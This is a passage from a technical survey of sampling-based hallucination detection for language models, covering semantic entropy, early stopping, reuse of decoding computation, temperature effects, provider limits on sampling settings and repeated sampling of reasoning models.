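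*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that also stops when the variance is low enough, but steers sampling towards different meanings instead of relying on random draws alone. It needed about 50% fewer answers than existing methods when the budget was small, and improved AUROC by an average of 12.6% with equal budgets. The method changes both the sampling and the stopping rule, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The baselines differ from those used by Ciosek and colleagues, so the 50% saving can't be compared directly with their 47%.

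Stopping early saves computation but not necessarily waiting time. A server can generate ten answers in parallel, but a stopping rule requires checking each answer before generating the next. Drawing two or three at a time would be a compromise. The calculations between draws take little computation. Generating all the answers for the experiments took over a week on one graphics processor, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor.

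### Reusing computation between answers

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, keep the number of answers the same and reduce the cost of each one. Repeated answers often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", and a language model normally repeats the same calculation for each of them. Their Decoding Memory Pipeline avoids this:

1. Store each finished answer together with the token scores that the model calculated at every step.
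2. While generating a new answer, check whether its text so far matches the beginning of a stored one.
3. If it does, draw the next token from the stored scores without running the model.
4. If it doesn't, run the model as usual.

The stored scores match those the model would recalculate, and the draw is still random. The answers at this stage therefore have the same distribution as ordinary samples, so any detector should perform as before.

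On each of four datasets, more than 70% of pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B shared a beginning, and the shared beginnings made up more than 25% of the words. Skipping 25% of the steps would make generation at most 1.33 times as fast. The actual saving can be larger, because a new answer can match any of the stored ones. Still, Gao and colleagues' largest reported speed-up, a factor of three, requires skipping about two thirds of the steps.

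Annealed decoding is meant to increase reuse by making unimportant tokens more predictable. It treats a token as unimportant if its internal representation is similar to that of the prompt's last token. Whenever it reuses such a token's stored scores, it multiplies them by a factor η greater than 1, which is the same as dividing the temperature by η. If η = 1.1, three reuses lower an initial temperature of 1 to 0.75 at that position.

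#### Temperature affects both savings and disagreement

Lowering the temperature for all tokens also increases reuse, but it makes alternative answers rarer. In a hypothetical example, an answer has five opening tokens and one key token that determines its meaning. At T = 1, each opening token has three options with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the key token has three options with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

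| T | Two answers share all five opening tokens | Two answers differ in the key token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 32% |

Lowering T from 1 to 0.8 greatly increases the overlap and removes little of the disagreement. Lowering it further to 0.5 saves more computation but removes much more of the disagreement that detection relies on. The best compromise depends on the model's probabilities, as it does for detection without reuse.

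Annealed decoding aims to avoid this trade-off by sharpening only the words that don't carry the answer. In support, Gao and colleagues grouped answers by sentence template and found nearly the same accuracy in each group. But the rule for choosing unimportant tokens could fail when the answer repeats a word from the question, as in "Which river is longer, the Nile or the Amazon?" Sharpening the choice between the two names would hide the disagreement that the detector relies on. Annealing also makes later answers depend on earlier ones, so ten answers may contain less independent information than ten ordinary draws.

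Gao and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three times with no loss of AUROC on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and HaluEval. The method isn't designed to improve the entropy estimate, so unchanged detection performance is the intended result. It requires control over the software that runs the model, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

Early stopping saves a smaller share of compute when it is combined with reuse. The first answer takes the full amount of compute because there is nothing to reuse. If each later answer takes a quarter as much, ten answers take as much compute as 3.25 answers without reuse, and five take as much as 2. Halving the number of answers then reduces total compute by only 38%.

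## Observations on current models and their interfaces

Better estimators and more efficient sampling help only if the sampled answers disagree. Recent models often give ten answers that a detector treats as equivalent, and some interfaces no longer let users raise the temperature to get more variety.

*From Tokens to Semantics*, a September 2026 study from the bank BNY, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on seven benchmarks of 30 to 200 questions each. It drew ten answers per question at T = 1, or twenty for reading handwritten cheques. GPT-4.1 classified the answers as hallucinated or not.

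The study calculates "standard" semantic entropy from cluster counts, so this is the discrete version. It forms the clusters with an embedding model rather than an entailment classifier. The model turns each answer into a vector, and the answer joins the first cluster whose representative is similar enough. The similarity threshold was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset.

### When ten answers form one cluster

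The share of hallucinated answers that came from single-cluster questions ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on Financial Summaries, a benchmark in which models summarise invented financial texts full of similar names and figures.

These shares limit how well discrete semantic entropy can work. A wrong answer from a single-cluster question scores zero, so at best it ties with a correct answer. If s is the share of such wrong answers, then

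AUROC ≤ (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

On Financial Summaries, the limit is 0.505 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.504, so the single clusters explain almost the whole failure. On AmbigQA, the limit is 0.805 and the model scored 0.631. Correct answers also vary on AmbigQA. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction.

The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4. The next part explains the last two columns.

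| Benchmark | Questions | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Variation in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 198 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial Summaries | 171 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 199 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 200 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long-Text QA | 30 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
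| Handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured in 2024. They used different questions and an entailment classifier, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the gap. Coverage corrections changed these values by at most 0.025, because there is nothing to correct when all ten answers share a cluster.

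The datasets are small, and on each the best method's 95% interval overlaps that of at least one rival. Some gaps between methods are still clear. For GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, standard semantic entropy scored 0.506 (interval 0.42 to 0.59), while a score based on token probabilities reached 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81). Long-Text QA, with 30 questions, is too small to support such a comparison. GPT-5.1's AUROC values there are all multiples of 1/125, which implies that the questions split into groups of 25 and 5.

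### Does coarse clustering hide disagreement?

A single cluster can mean that the model gave the same answer each time, or that the clustering step merged different answers. In one finance question, the correct date was 15 December 2022, and the hallucinated answer changed only the year. An embedding model may rate two such answers as nearly identical.

The graded similarity score, called von Neumann entropy, avoids the threshold. The usual calculation puts the similarities between all pairs of N answers into an N × N matrix and divides it by N, so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these eigenvalues.

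In an invented example, five summaries report growth of 3.2% and five report 3.7%, but are otherwise identical. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.95, the threshold of 0.90 used for Financial Summaries puts all ten in one cluster, and standard semantic entropy is zero. The eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, which give a graded score of 0.12. Ten identical summaries would score zero on both measures, so only the graded score distinguishes them from this case.

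On Financial Summaries, GPT-5.4 fits this explanation, scoring 0.750 with the graded score and 0.492 with standard semantic entropy. The other models don't fit it, since the graded score reached only 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.496 for GPT-5.1 and 0.306 for Llama. The Llama result means that its faithful summaries usually varied more than its hallucinated ones.

One possible reason is that graded similarity also responds to wording. If ten summaries report the same facts in different words and every pair has a similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.28, more than twice the score of the summaries that disagreed about a figure.

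The study also repeated the clustering for GPT-4.1-mini with five thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98. On Financial Summaries, the best of four entropy scores never exceeded 0.508, so stricter clustering didn't recover a useful signal from this model's summaries. On the cheques, the best of the four ranged from 0.563 to 0.644 depending on the threshold.

The last column of the table, the TopK score, gives more evidence of hidden variation. TopK normally adds the average entropy over the most probable tokens at each position to the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero and the score was just the variance.

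For a model that answers without hidden reasoning, ten identical answers would have practically the same log-probability and therefore almost no variance. On the cheques, this variance reached an AUROC of 0.812 while the clusters reached 0.500, so the sampled answers must have differed in some way that the clusters missed, though not necessarily in meaning. On SQuAD, answer length was the strongest signal in nearly all the study's runs, which may reflect the short answers this task requires more than it reflects hallucination.

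Token probabilities help with only some single-cluster questions. On six of the seven datasets, the median TopK score for these questions was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. However, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the score were uninformative.

Coarse clustering therefore explains part of the poor performance on GPT-5.4, but it isn't a general explanation for all four models.

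### Varying temperature and sample count

In the study's sweep over five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, raising the temperature generally increased variety, leaving fewer single-cluster questions, but did not consistently improve AUROC.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the single-cluster share fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the temperature rose. At the highest temperature, about four in five questions still had no measurable disagreement.

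The clearest AUROC figures come from Stacked, a classifier that is trained on labelled answers and combines cluster-based scores with token probabilities, so it is not a pure consistency detector. Its AUROC on AmbigQA fell from 0.700 at T = 0.5 to 0.461 at T = 1.2, but on HotpotQA it rose from 0.634 to 0.706 between the same temperatures.

The study suggests that HotpotQA benefits from high temperatures because more of its questions then have several clusters. AmbigQA doesn't fit this account, since its share of questions with a single cluster was highest at the temperature where AUROC peaked. That share was also higher at T = 0.5 than at T = 0.3, the opposite of what theory predicts, which suggests that chance noticeably affected the results from about 200 questions.

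A second run of GPT-4.1-mini shows roughly how large such chance effects are. With newly generated answers at the default settings, Stacked's average AUROC changed from 0.550 to 0.458 on AmbigQA and from 0.599 to 0.664 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA change of 0.065 is almost as large as the supposed temperature effect of 0.072.

The temperature effect on AmbigQA is larger, at 0.239. But the best and worst of five equally good runs would typically differ by roughly 0.19 here, about twice the gap between two runs. Lower temperatures may really work better on AmbigQA, but this sweep is weak evidence for that.

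The same study varied the number of answers from 3 to 20. Ten answers gave the highest average AUROC over the six text datasets, but the best number differed between datasets, and performance didn't rise steadily with more answers. This doesn't show that ten is the best choice in general, because a single AUROC on these datasets often has a margin of error of 0.08 to 0.10, and a small lead over seven or fifteen answers could easily be due to chance.

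The cheque results match the theory more closely. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, sampling more answers generally improved the best meaning-based score, while TopK and the trained classifiers changed little. Meaning-based scores can detect doubt only when alternative answers appear in the sample, whereas token probabilities can reveal it without them. The researchers kept these sweeps separate from their main results because they could not fully verify the scoring.

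### Errors that a model almost always repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time and an alternative 2% of the time, the chance of seeing the alternative at least once in N independent draws is 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

| N | Chance of seeing the alternative |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A 95% chance of finding the alternative requires 149 draws. Finding it still doesn't expose the error, because correct answers have rare alternatives too. Extra draws cannot correct this error, which is one of the stubborn errors described in the section on small samples.

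If the answers are single tokens, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the alternative's probability from 0.04% to 12.5%, and the chance of seeing it in ten draws from 0.4% to 74%. But alternatives to correct answers also become more common, so the detector can still rank the error as safer than a correct answer, as in the theory section.

*HACK* found errors of this kind on questions that the model could answer. It selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at T = 0.5. It then asked the same questions with a different but natural introduction, such as a request for help with a tricky question, and collected the new errors. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

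Between 9% and 43% of these errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the share was 20.0% for the base version of Mistral and 31.2% for the instruction-tuned version. The certainty threshold was the one that best separated correct answers from errors, so even a well-tuned cutoff would miss these high-certainty errors.

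These figures come from ten answers at T = 1. When *HACK* repeated the semantic entropy measurement on the Mistral models at T = 0.5, it found more high-certainty hallucinations. The calculation above predicts this, since a lower temperature makes rare alternatives rarer. The increase doesn't show that AUROC fell, because a lower temperature also reduces the entropy of correct answers.

Rewording the prompt may expose errors that repeated sampling does not. *HACK* compared the high-certainty errors that occurred under pairs of different prompt introductions. With semantic entropy on Natural Questions, 13% to 27% of the questions that had such an error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. This overlap is greater than chance would predict, but most high-certainty errors appeared under only one of the two introductions.

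A detector that samples answers to several wordings of a question could pick up this difference. *HACK* didn't test such a detector, and it used only questions the model was known to be able to answer. If a model has learned a misconception, it may make the same error with every wording.

### Which models still accept sampling settings

Some providers have removed the settings that most of the experiments in earlier sections varied. Anthropic did so in stages for its Claude models. According to its *Release Notes* for August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top-p but not both in one request. Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

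OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 (*Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*) and Claude Sonnet 5 (*Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*).

On 20 August 2026, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library removed all three parameters from its standard text-generation methods, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. This suggests a general policy rather than an exception for a few models. The table summarises the model rules documented in these sources.

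| Model | Temperature, top-p and top-k | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Temperature or top-p, not both | Retired on 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, not both | Retirement planned for 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepts non-default values | Available in November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not supported | Available in November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not supported | Succeeded by Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 |
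| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | Launched on 7 October 2026 |

The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is based on a note dated 3 November 2026, in which Anthropic warns that text generated with non-default values might not carry its watermark.

Ignored settings are harder to notice than rejected ones, which stop the experiment with an error. OpenRouter ignores the three parameters for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, so a temperature sweep would run normally but draw from the same distribution every time. The researcher could then conclude that the detector is insensitive to temperature. Researchers can check for this by drawing a few dozen answers to open-ended prompts at the lowest and highest settings and comparing how many are distinct.

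Rules for these settings differ between providers and between model versions, so a setting that worked in a published experiment may have no effect on a later version of the same model. People who run open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 on their own hardware fully control temperature, other decoding settings and sample count.

Access to token probabilities can also be limited. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, which removed half of the TopK score. On GPT-4.1-mini, using three candidates instead of one improved TopK's AUROC on the finance and law questions from 0.621 to 0.721. Discrete semantic entropy doesn't need token probabilities, but when all sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, those probabilities may be the only remaining signal.

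### What users can still change

Users who can't set the temperature can still choose the number of answers, the prompt wording, the clustering method and the score. However, they can't generate the main answer at a low temperature and the sampled answers at a higher one, so both come from the same distribution.

This makes accidental slips in the main answer more common. Entropy can't identify them (see the section on temperature experiments), but checking whether the sampled answers agree with the main answer can. For example, if the main answer to question A from the theory section is the alternative with probability 0.06, about 94% of the sampled answers will disagree with it.

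For short answers, the system could also show the user the most common sampled answer. With ten draws on question A, this answer is correct more than 99% of the time. Showing it restores much of the benefit of a low answer temperature, although it can't correct an error the model usually repeats.

Some Claude models also have an effort setting, which adjusts how much the model reasons before it answers. On Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September 2026, users can't turn reasoning off but can change the effort. Lower effort might make samples cheaper and more varied. It might also introduce mistakes that the main answer, written with more effort, would not contain, so disagreement would no longer measure the main answer's reliability. A fair test would keep the main answers fixed and vary only the effort used for the samples.

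### Repeated sampling of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before its final answer. Repeating the question usually produces new reasoning as well as a new answer. If r is one possible chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer with meaning c to question x is

P(c|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) · P(c|x, r)

A reasoning model's final answer can vary between samples even if the model is nearly certain of it once the reasoning is complete. Suppose 60% of reasoning chains about sotorasib conclude that its target is KRAS G12C, 40% conclude that it is G12D, and the model then states its conclusion with probability 0.99. The entropy of the answers across repeated samples is 0.67 nats, but confidence computed from the token probabilities of any single answer is 99%, whichever target it names.

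This favours counting answers over weighting them by the probabilities of their final tokens. If only 5% of reasoning chains led to G12D, the entropy would be about 0.20. A detector that weighted the two answers by their final-token probabilities, 0.99 for each, would give them equal weight and report 0.69 as soon as both had appeared.

The reasoning also has to be regenerated for each sampled answer. In this example, ten final answers sampled after the same chain of reasoning would all agree about 90% of the time, even though the model reaches the other conclusion in two out of five cases.

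Sampling is more expensive when the model reasons again for each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. If reasoning and answer together take 2,000 tokens, all billed as output, ten extra answers cost 40 cents. Ten 50-token answers without reasoning would cost 1 cent at the same price. Prompt caching lowers the input cost but not the cost of the reasoning.

There is little evidence on how reasoning affects detection. The temperature comparison in *Mind the Gap*, described earlier, included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B but didn't test the effect of reasoning. *From Tokens to Semantics* doesn't state how much reasoning GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did before they answered, so we can't tell from its low scores whether reasoning helps or hurts detection. A direct test would compare the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off, and count how many of the remaining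 errors fall into a single cluster.
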